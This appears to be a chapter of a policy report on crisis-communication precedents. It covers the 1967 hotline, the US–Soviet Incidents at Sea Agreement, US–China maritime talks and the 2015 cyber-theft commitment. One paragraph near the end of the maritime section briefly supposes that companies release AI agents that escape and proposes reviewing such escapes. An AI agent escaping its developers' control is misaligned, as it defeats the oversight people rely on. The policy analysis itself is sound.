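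War between Israel and its Arab neighbours led to the first serious use of the hotline. A message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. on 5 June 1967, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. President Johnson's answer, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967), left at 8:57 and arrived in Moscow two minutes later. The two leaders had exchanged 20 messages by the time the war ended on 10 June.

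The hotline was most useful on 8 June, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and killed 34 of its crew. Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and told Kosygin that they were only going to investigate. Without that message, the Soviet navy might have thought the Americans were joining the war. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

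Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten that the Soviet Union would take action, "including military", if Israel did not stop fighting. He and Johnson exchanged six more messages in just over three hours, and the fighting ended. Johnson's replies contained no threats, though he moved American warships closer to Syria.

Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis. It can be too fast for the rest of a government to keep up with. On 10 June Moscow told a KGB officer to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but the lunch came too late to affect the leaders' exchange. The line had also gone unused from 12 May to 4 June, while the crisis was growing and a frank message might have done more good.

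### Rules for ships that meet

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other so closely that they sometimes collided, and pilots flew threateningly low over the other side's ships. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. During the negotiations, a Soviet interpreter said privately that Soviet admirals were worried about their own young captains, some of whom had little experience of handling ships far from home. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions because they kept to practical matters and avoided political publicity. The two navies' leaders signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

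The agreement requires ships to avoid collisions by remaining "well clear" of each other, but sets no distance in metres (quoted in Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*). The Federation of American Scientists lists its other main rules. Captains must not interfere with the other navy's formations, and must use recognised international signals when manoeuvring nearby. They may not simulate attacks, throw objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights into their bridges. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side should normally give three to five days' notice of an exercise that could endanger shipping or aircraft. In 1973 a protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

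An officer who saw a breach reported it to his own navy, which complained through the other country's naval attaché in its own capital. Officers from the two navies met once a year to review the incidents.

Pedrozo (2012) reports that the number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement's entry into force. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that they were still far less frequent than in the 1960s. The agreement can't be credited with the whole decline, because relations were improving generally in 1972. Incidents had also become much rarer in late 1968 and 1969, before the agreement, and then increased in 1970. But Lehman identified particular habits that had changed, which is better evidence of the agreement's effect than the totals.

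Neither navy needed inspectors, because every breach had witnesses. If a sailor shone a searchlight into another ship's bridge, the crew there could photograph him, and their navy could complain the same day. The evidence came from what the crew could already see from their own deck, so collecting it exposed no secrets. The agreement left out encounters between submerged submarines, which are much harder to observe and which both navies preferred not to discuss.

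### Complaints during a bad year

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 tested the annual reviews. In April 1980, the United States sent the USS *Harlan County* to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days. Two more incidents followed, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May, according to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022).

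M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued against skipping the review. He said the Soviet Union might claim that the Americans had breached the agreement and demand to renegotiate it, and that the US Navy could use the review to seek redress for the *Harlan County* incident. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the more lavish entertainment to show their displeasure. Their hosts were rather hurt and repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

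Meetings in the next three years were equally plain. Soviet officers who might once have toured New York and Newport visited a home and garden shop in Virginia. But the talks worked, and Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) described dangerous Russian flights near American forces in spring 2016 as "rare hiccups" in an accord that had lasted 44 years.

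### The American record with China

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It provides for regular meetings between officers of about the same ranks as in the Soviet case. But it contained no detailed rules for ships and aircraft, according to *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012). The Americans wanted to use the meetings to develop such rules, while the Chinese wanted to discuss wider political and military questions.

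On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The fighter pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed on the Chinese island of Hainan without permission, and China held its 24 crew for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew several Chinese generals, but for hours nobody in Beijing returned his calls. Each government blamed the other's pilot, which shows that two sides can disagree about who caused a collision even when both crews can see it.

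Military contacts then stopped for more than a year, mainly because the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, cut them. Meetings resumed but did not prevent another confrontation in 2009, when five Chinese vessels harassed an American survey ship, the *Impeccable*, and a crewman on one of them tried to catch its towed sonar with a grappling hook. The two militaries adopted voluntary rules of behaviour in 2014 and 2015.

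In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China responded by cancelling three sets of military talks, including the maritime meetings. Some contact continued, and the two countries' defence ministers met in Cambodia that November. But on 4 February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. The Pentagon then asked for a call between the ministers, and China refused. Its defence ministry said American conduct had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

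At Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military talks. Biden told reporters afterwards that either leader could call the other and be heard immediately, but no publicly known emergency tested this while he was in office. The maritime meetings resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. American officials said in early 2024 that dangerous Chinese interceptions of their aircraft had become much rarer. This improvement came before the meetings resumed, so it was probably due more to an order from China's leaders than to the meetings.

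Contacts have since increased. A crisis communication group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. From 18 to 20 November, naval officers met in Shanghai to review how the two sides had followed the rules of behaviour, and they agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But the militaries have not finished the accident-prevention memorandum that China announced in September. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* relays a report that differing views within the American administration have slowed the work, so Beijing may not be the main cause of the delay.

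### A seat belt for a speeding driver

Some Chinese officers have an argument for China's silence, which American officials tend to describe as a failure of communication. They compare a crisis channel to a seat belt, which makes speeding less dangerous and so gives a driver less reason to slow down. They see the United States as the driver because its ships and aircraft collect intelligence off the Chinese coast.

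Most of this surveillance takes place in China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore. The US government and most others think foreign forces may operate there freely. China considers surveillance there hostile and illegal, and believes the Americans could end the danger by staying away. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft not to come close. He advised their governments to mind their own business.

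On that view, making the patrols safer helps the United States. China can't stop them without using force, but it can make them risky and hope that the Americans decide to come less often. Redden and Saunders connect this to Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government deters its rival by allowing a real possibility of an accident. Schelling had suggested the hotline, but this idea also explains why a government might not want one. A Chinese officer told American counterparts that the safety of Chinese crews mattered, but that national security came first.

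Some invented numbers show that the argument can be sound. Suppose that each American flight costs China 1 unit in lost secrets. It also has a 1 per cent chance of a collision, and one collision in ten leads to a crisis that costs China 1,000. Each flight then costs China

1 + 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 2.

If a hotline reduced the chance that a collision becomes a crisis from 10 to 4 per cent, the harm to China from each flight would fall from 2 to 1.4. But China would still be worse off if the hotline encouraged the Americans to increase their flights by more than about 43 per cent.

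China can add that Washington asks for calls on its own terms. In 2023 the United States destroyed the balloon and then wanted to talk, which Beijing could see as a request to help limit the consequences of an action the Americans had already taken. Washington has also cut military contacts in anger, in 1989 after the killings around Tiananmen Square and again in 2001. It kept Li under sanctions throughout his time as defence minister while complaining that he would not meet his American counterpart.

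The weakest part of the argument is the claim that danger deters American patrols. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of its aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade, and the patrols continued. If danger doesn't deter them, China is risking a collision for very little benefit. The seat belt comparison also fits the balloon incident badly, because the craft that had strayed was Chinese. Beijing said it was a civilian weather balloon that the wind had blown off course. If so, China had good reason to telephone Washington before the United States shot it down.

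### Suspension as a penalty

Cancelling military talks is a convenient way for a government to punish a rival, because it makes headlines, hurts nobody immediately and is easy to reverse. The punishment works best when the rival wants the talks more than the government does. American appeals to keep channels open therefore made closing them more tempting for China in 2022.

Cifrino's advice of 1980 shows that the prospect of useful results can protect a channel. He opposed postponing the talks because the US Navy had eight incidents to complain about and expected the complaints to have some effect. China had less to lose in 2022, because it most wanted the meetings to bring an end to American surveillance, which the American officers attending had no power to offer.

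### Why Moscow had more reason to cooperate

Redden and Saunders give three main reasons for the Soviet Union's interest in an agreement. It feared that a clash at sea could lead to a much larger war, its relations with Washington were improving, and its ships and aircraft were by then watching the Americans much as the Americans watched them. Rules that protected American crews therefore also protected Soviet ones. The Soviet navy also gained standing at home as the only Soviet service with a formal link to its American counterpart. The Chinese navy, by contrast, gains support at home by confronting the Americans near China's coast.

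They expected some of this to change in 10 to 15 years (between 2022 and 2027), as China's navy grew and travelled further. The navy has done both, and Chinese intelligence ships have sailed near Alaska and Hawaii. But China suspended the talks in 2022, which suggests that disputes over sovereignty matter more than whether both sides do the same kind of spying.

The Black Sea provides some support for this. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones that had entered waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage. The 1972 agreement could not settle the underlying dispute about the law near the Soviet coast. The two governments ended that dispute in 1989 by publishing a joint interpretation of the right of passage. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* summarises Pedrozo's view that no such solution is available with China, because the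 American and Chinese readings of the law of the sea cannot be reconciled. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* is more hopeful and suggests using the annual review of incidents to examine the terms on which the two countries disagree.

### Who answers, and with what authority

The failures of 2001 and 2023 probably had different causes. In 2023 a minister refused a call as a matter of policy, while in 2001 it is more likely that no official felt able to speak. Chinese commanders share authority with political commissars, and the military answers to a commission led by the head of the Communist Party. An officer who described the collision to the Americans before the leaders had settled on an account of it would have taken a serious personal risk.

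Collective leadership slows a reply but doesn't necessarily prevent it. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, probably produced the Soviet hotline messages during the 1967 Six-Day War. It met throughout the war, but on 6 June about ten hours passed between its decision on one message and Moscow sending it.

An incident channel can reduce that delay if each government decides in advance what its duty officers may say. These officers would need standing permission to acknowledge a message, say whether they recognise the ship, aircraft or AI agent involved, and pass on urgent safety instructions. They could leave blame and apologies to ministers. SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) similarly reserves serious political and legal disputes for the most senior leaders and recommends that governments handle other naval risks differently.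 Standing permissions would not help if leaders had ordered officers not to answer.

Regular meetings seem to matter more than the telephone for preventing incidents. A call after a near-collision might calm two governments, but the annual reviews changed how American pilots approached Soviet bombers. Meetings are not enough without specific rules for judging an incident, as the first decade of the agreement with China showed. The telephone is most valuable in the first few hours, when one government can explain something the other is about to misread, such as Johnson's decision to send aircraft towards the *Liberty*.

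Beijing could well regard a channel for AI incidents as another safety measure that makes risky behavior easier, because it would let American companies keep releasing agents that escape as long as somebody reported the escapes. A regular review would address that objection better than a hotline, because Chinese officials could ask what a company had changed since its last escape and raise the matter again the next year if it had changed nothing.

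## The US–China cyber theft commitment of 2015

On 25 September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack into companies to steal secrets to benefit their own countries' businesses. Like the ban on germ weapons, the promise had no inspectors to check it. But most of the victims were private firms, and the companies they hired to investigate break-ins had been counting Chinese break-ins for years. There is more data on this promise than on any other unverified promise about software between the two countries.

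### A ban on one motive for hacking

The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) states that neither government will "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) contains the same sentence, and Xi repeated the substance of it at a press conference. Nobody could later dispute that China had made this promise, whereas they could dispute whether it had made one in the Shenzhen understanding on military AI.

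It was easy to dispute whether China had broken the commitment, because a breach required that a hacker stole business information, that a government ordered or knowingly supported the theft, and that the purpose was to help companies. According to the Obama administration's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion Chinese people, and Obama accepted this.

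The commitment still allowed ordinary espionage. Personnel records on more than 20 million people had been stolen from a federal office, and in 2015 American officials had traced the theft to China. Bing's *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement* points out that the commitment might not cover such a theft. Segal and Laskai, in *A New Old Threat*, think it might also not cover attacks on defence contractors or on makers of technology with both civilian and military uses.

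Obama said that the United States did not steal for commercial gain, so by his account the promise required a large change from China but none from his own government. The Chinese government had earlier called the distinction between commercial theft and other spying hypocritical, especially after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American spying in 2013. A Chinese official could reasonably object that the rule banned only the hacking the United States complained about and left it free to continue its own. Xi's government still accepted the rule, and later made similar promises to Britain, Australia and Canada.

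The two presidents also set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue that would meet twice a year. The ministers would review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with investigations. Officials could use the hotline when problems arose with a request, so it was more a channel for complaints than a crisis line like the military hotlines. The dialogue gave neither side any power to check whether the other government was stealing.

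### The pressure before Xi's visit

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant traced years of cyber theft from companies to a unit of the Chinese army. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for stealing trade secrets from companies including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. The United States had never before charged foreign officials with hacking for commercial gain. China protested and suspended the two governments' working group on cyber issues.

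In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people and companies that profited from hacking. By the end of August, newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing to use the order against China. On 16 September, nine days before the summit, he described the theft of trade secrets as "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

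The Treasury drafted sanctions, but the White House held them back in the hope that the threat would be more useful, the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported. Sanctions would have spoiled Xi's first state visit to Washington. Segal and Laskai write that Beijing responded by sending Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate an agreement. Obama said publicly that he could still use sanctions for past thefts as well as future ones.

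The threat of sanctions clearly led to the negotiation, but sanctions alone would not have produced a definition of forbidden hacking that both presidents repeated in public. The indictment also harmed diplomacy by halting the only regular talks on the subject for more than a year.

### FireEye's count of break-ins

The most detailed study of what happened next is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye examined 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests, and identified 262 break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016. Of these, 182 affected American organisations and 80 affected organisations in 25 other countries.

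The monthly count of active break-ins fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). An intruder who stayed in a network for six months presumably appears in six monthly totals, so the count would also fall if victims removed intruders faster.

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. If the count had fallen evenly from 70 to five over those 25 months, it would have dropped by about 10 per cent a month and reached

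70 × 0.9¹⁷ ≈ 12

by September 2015. About nine-tenths of the decline would then have come before the promise. The real decline was less even, and FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, which it thought someone might have arranged to avoid bad publicity.

Thirteen of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. FireEye describes ten cases from about this period. In one, three groups entered the networks of four firms in the semiconductor business. In another, a group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company. FireEye does not report seeing business files leave a network after the promise in any of the ten cases, although some intruders had packed files as if to send them.

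Evidence from other security companies was mixed. CrowdStrike reported in October 2015 that Chinese-linked hackers had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the agreement, starting the day after the presidents announced it. Kurt Baumgartner of the Russian firm Kaspersky Lab saw a burst of new spying on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea from late 2015. One group appeared to have stopped attacking American energy companies and turned to government and diplomatic targets in Russia and its neighbours, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016).

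American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye that the change was part of Xi's effort to tighten his control of the military, as Sanger (2016) reported in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*.

### What the counts could miss

FireEye could count only the break-ins that it or its customers found. If Chinese hackers had become better at hiding, the count would have fallen even without a drop in theft. But for this to explain the whole decline, the share of break-ins that FireEye detected would have had to fall at least fourteenfold, for example from 70 per cent to 5 per cent. Better concealment probably explains some of the decline, but it is very unlikely to explain all of it.

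In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2015, intruders had typically been inside the network for nearly five months before anyone discovered them. FireEye published its study in June 2016, so it could not yet have known about many of that spring's break-ins. The lowest counts, which seem to show the agreement working, are therefore the least complete. This delay does not affect the finding that the decline began in 2014, because investigators had two years to discover the cases from that year.

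Motive is even harder to establish than numbers. Laura Galante, FireEye's head of threat intelligence, told Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) that it was hard to know whether intruders worked for a state and whether they wanted commercial or military information. Navigation software can guide a delivery van or a missile, and FireEye says it often cannot classify such a theft without seeing what the thief did with the data. If an analyst were 80 per cent sure of each of three independent judgements (that hackers had taken business secrets, that the government was behind the theft and that it meant to help companies), the chance that the commitment had been broken would be only about 51 per cent (0.8³).

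American intelligence agencies had the same difficulty. Admiral Michael Rogers, then head of the National Security Agency (NSA), told senators in April 2016 that Chinese hackers were still targeting American companies. He said it was still unclear whether they passed what they took to Chinese businesses.

### The accusations of 2017 and 2018

In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, with hacking the financial analysis firm Moody's Analytics, the German manufacturer Siemens and the satellite positioning company Trimble. The alleged thefts from Trimble took place between December 2015 and March 2016, just after the promise and during the months when FireEye's count was lowest. Private researchers had linked Boyusec to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, but the indictment did not accuse the Chinese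 government of any involvement. The thefts would have breached the agreement only if the government was involved.

On 8 November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. He also said that the question was not clear-cut and that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015. C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018) quotes him as saying that China's behaviour had deteriorated over the previous year. The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that the accusation had no factual basis.

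The following month, the Justice Department charged two men who, it said, had worked with the Tianjin branch of the Ministry of State Security and had gained access to dozens of companies, partly by hacking firms that managed their computer networks. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the hacking violated the 2015 promise. The defendants were in China, so no American court tested the evidence.

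The date of an indictment can also be misleading. In October 2018 the Justice Department charged Chinese intelligence officers with stealing aircraft engine technology, but it said the hacking had ended in May 2015, before China made the commitment.

### Four explanations for the decline

The possible causes predict different things about when detections should have fallen and who should have benefited.

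| Cause | When break-ins should fall | Whose networks should become safer |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement | After September 2015 | Companies in the US and other countries with a similar promise |
| The indictment and threat of sanctions | After May 2014, and again around August 2015 | Mostly American companies |
| Reorganisation of the Chinese military | While units are merging, with a recovery later | All targets of military hackers, in every country |
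| The anti-corruption drive | From 2013, and faster once it reaches senior officers | Targets of officers hacking for private profit, in every country |

The agreement is a poor explanation for the start of the decline. When break-ins began to fall, the working group had just stopped meeting and nobody was close to a deal. Chinese leaders might have reduced hacking in the summer of 2015 because they expected an agreement, but that explains little of the decline in 2014.

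The indictment is a much better explanation, because the decline began within weeks of it. Beijing might have concluded that easily detected theft by military units would now have consequences. FireEye thinks American pressure probably contributed. The drop before Xi's visit also suggests that Chinese leaders could restrain at least some hackers when they had a diplomatic reason to.

The domestic causes fit the timing about as well. Xi took charge of a new party body on internet security in February 2014, and the army set up a cyber intelligence centre that June. The anti-corruption drive had begun earlier, but the party did not expel Xu Caihou, who had been one of the country's two most senior officers, until June 2014. Officers hacking for private clients would have had good reason to stop that summer. The main military reorganisation, on 31 December 2015, came too late to start the decline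 but could have prolonged it. Mike Oppenheim, a manager at FireEye, told FCW that merging the army's cyber units might have caused an "administrative lull".

Knowing which countries were attacked should help show whether foreign pressure or domestic reform caused the decline, but the evidence is inconclusive. FireEye reports that break-ins fell across the United States and 25 other countries, which favours domestic causes. But nearly 70 per cent of its cases were American, and it does not publish separate monthly counts for other countries. Kaspersky's findings, and the increase in attacks on Southeast Asia that Segal and Laskai report, suggest instead that hackers moved away from American targets. Some of that new activity was political espionage, which the commitment did not cover.

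The groups did not all respond in the same way. One used the same tools against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016. Either it had received no order to stop, or it did not work for the government.

Domestic reform and American pressure probably combined to cause the decline, with the agreement helping to keep the numbers low for a year or two. The evidence is fairly strong that the agreement did not start the decline. It is much weaker on how much the indictment and Xi's reforms each contributed, because both became important in the same few months.

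### Why the theft came back

Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the renewed theft that security companies reported in 2018. In the first, Beijing never meant to stop. It was already planning to move the work from the army to the more skilful hackers of the Ministry of State Security, so it promised restraint during a lull that would have happened anyway. This would be the kind of easy promise Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described. The transfer would also explain why the later accusations concentrated on the ministry.

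The second explanation is that China kept the promise while it was useful and lost interest as relations worsened. A threat of sanctions can restrain a government only if it expects to avoid them by complying. The Trump administration was imposing tariffs and restricting Chinese technology companies anyway, so keeping the promise no longer protected China from much.

Joyce's dates slightly favor the first explanation, because he put the deterioration at about late 2017, before the main American tariffs on China took effect in July 2018. But Washington had opened the trade investigation in August 2017 that led to those tariffs, so Chinese leaders could already anticipate them. Both explanations may be partly true, since hackers who had moved to the ministry would have been ready when the political reasons for restraint weakened.

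### The dialogue and the hotline

The ministerial dialogue began on time, on 1 December 2015. At that first meeting, the two sides agreed on guidelines for requesting help and on how quickly to answer requests, according to the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). The Chinese participants included officials from the Ministry of State Security, the service the Americans later accused.

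Around the same time, Chinese state media reported that criminals had stolen the American personnel records, and the *Washington Post* reported that China had arrested several hackers for the theft. Although the dialogue could speed up China's answer, the Americans could not confirm that the people arrested were responsible.

The two American cabinet members missed the second meeting, in Beijing in June 2016, after a mass shooting in Orlando. An under secretary took their place, according to The Diplomat's *China-US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016). The third meeting was in December, and its participants recommended meeting once a year instead of twice.

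The hotline took much longer to set up. The presidents promised it in September 2015. Officials agreed on its scope and procedures the following June and planned to test it by September 2016. The Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) reported its launch that December, more than 14 months after the promise. If the AI incident channel of September 2026 took as long, it would open around December 2027. The cyber hotline was also simpler to design, because police forces already exchanged requests about hacking.

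After Trump took office, he and Xi replaced the arrangement with a Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, one of four new dialogues. When it met on 4 October 2017, both governments said everything they had agreed since 2015 remained valid, according to Federal Times' *Trump admin, China reaffirm commitment to 2015 cyber agreement* (2017). They also promised to make full use of the hotline (Digital Watch's *First US-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue takes place*). A year later, The Diplomat (2018) found that each of the four dialogues, which were meant to be annual, had met only once.

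There is no public record of a second meeting on cybersecurity, or of anyone using the hotline in a serious incident. Officials seem to have stopped scheduling meetings without any visible crisis. When Joyce made his accusation, the forum that might have examined it had not met for 13 months. Trade negotiators later took over the subject, and their January 2020 deal required China to treat electronic intrusion as a form of trade secret theft under its own law.

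### What the presidents claimed and what anyone could show

In 2015 Obama cautiously called the agreement progress, saying that the work was not finished and asking whether words would be "followed by actions". His attorney general, Lynch, and homeland security secretary, Johnson, went further. Their *Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch* presented the dialogue as a means of "ensuring that these commitments are upheld". But the dialogue covered how quickly police answered each other's requests, which could not ensure that either side kept its commitments. According to FireEye, some outside observers called the agreement a game changer, while sceptics dismissed it as a formality.

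Three years after the commitment, both sceptics and enthusiasts could find support in Joyce's remarks. American officials could show that detected attacks were well below their earlier level and that some theft from companies had continued. They could not establish in public how much of that theft the Chinese government had ordered to help its companies, or how much of the decline the agreement had caused.

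The promise was still useful to the Americans because it let them accuse China of breaking its own word instead of an American rule. When Rosenstein announced the charges in December 2018, Britain and several other allies joined the criticism. But the dispute continued, and in 2026 the US Treasury was accusing Chinese companies of stealing trade secrets, this time from AI developers.
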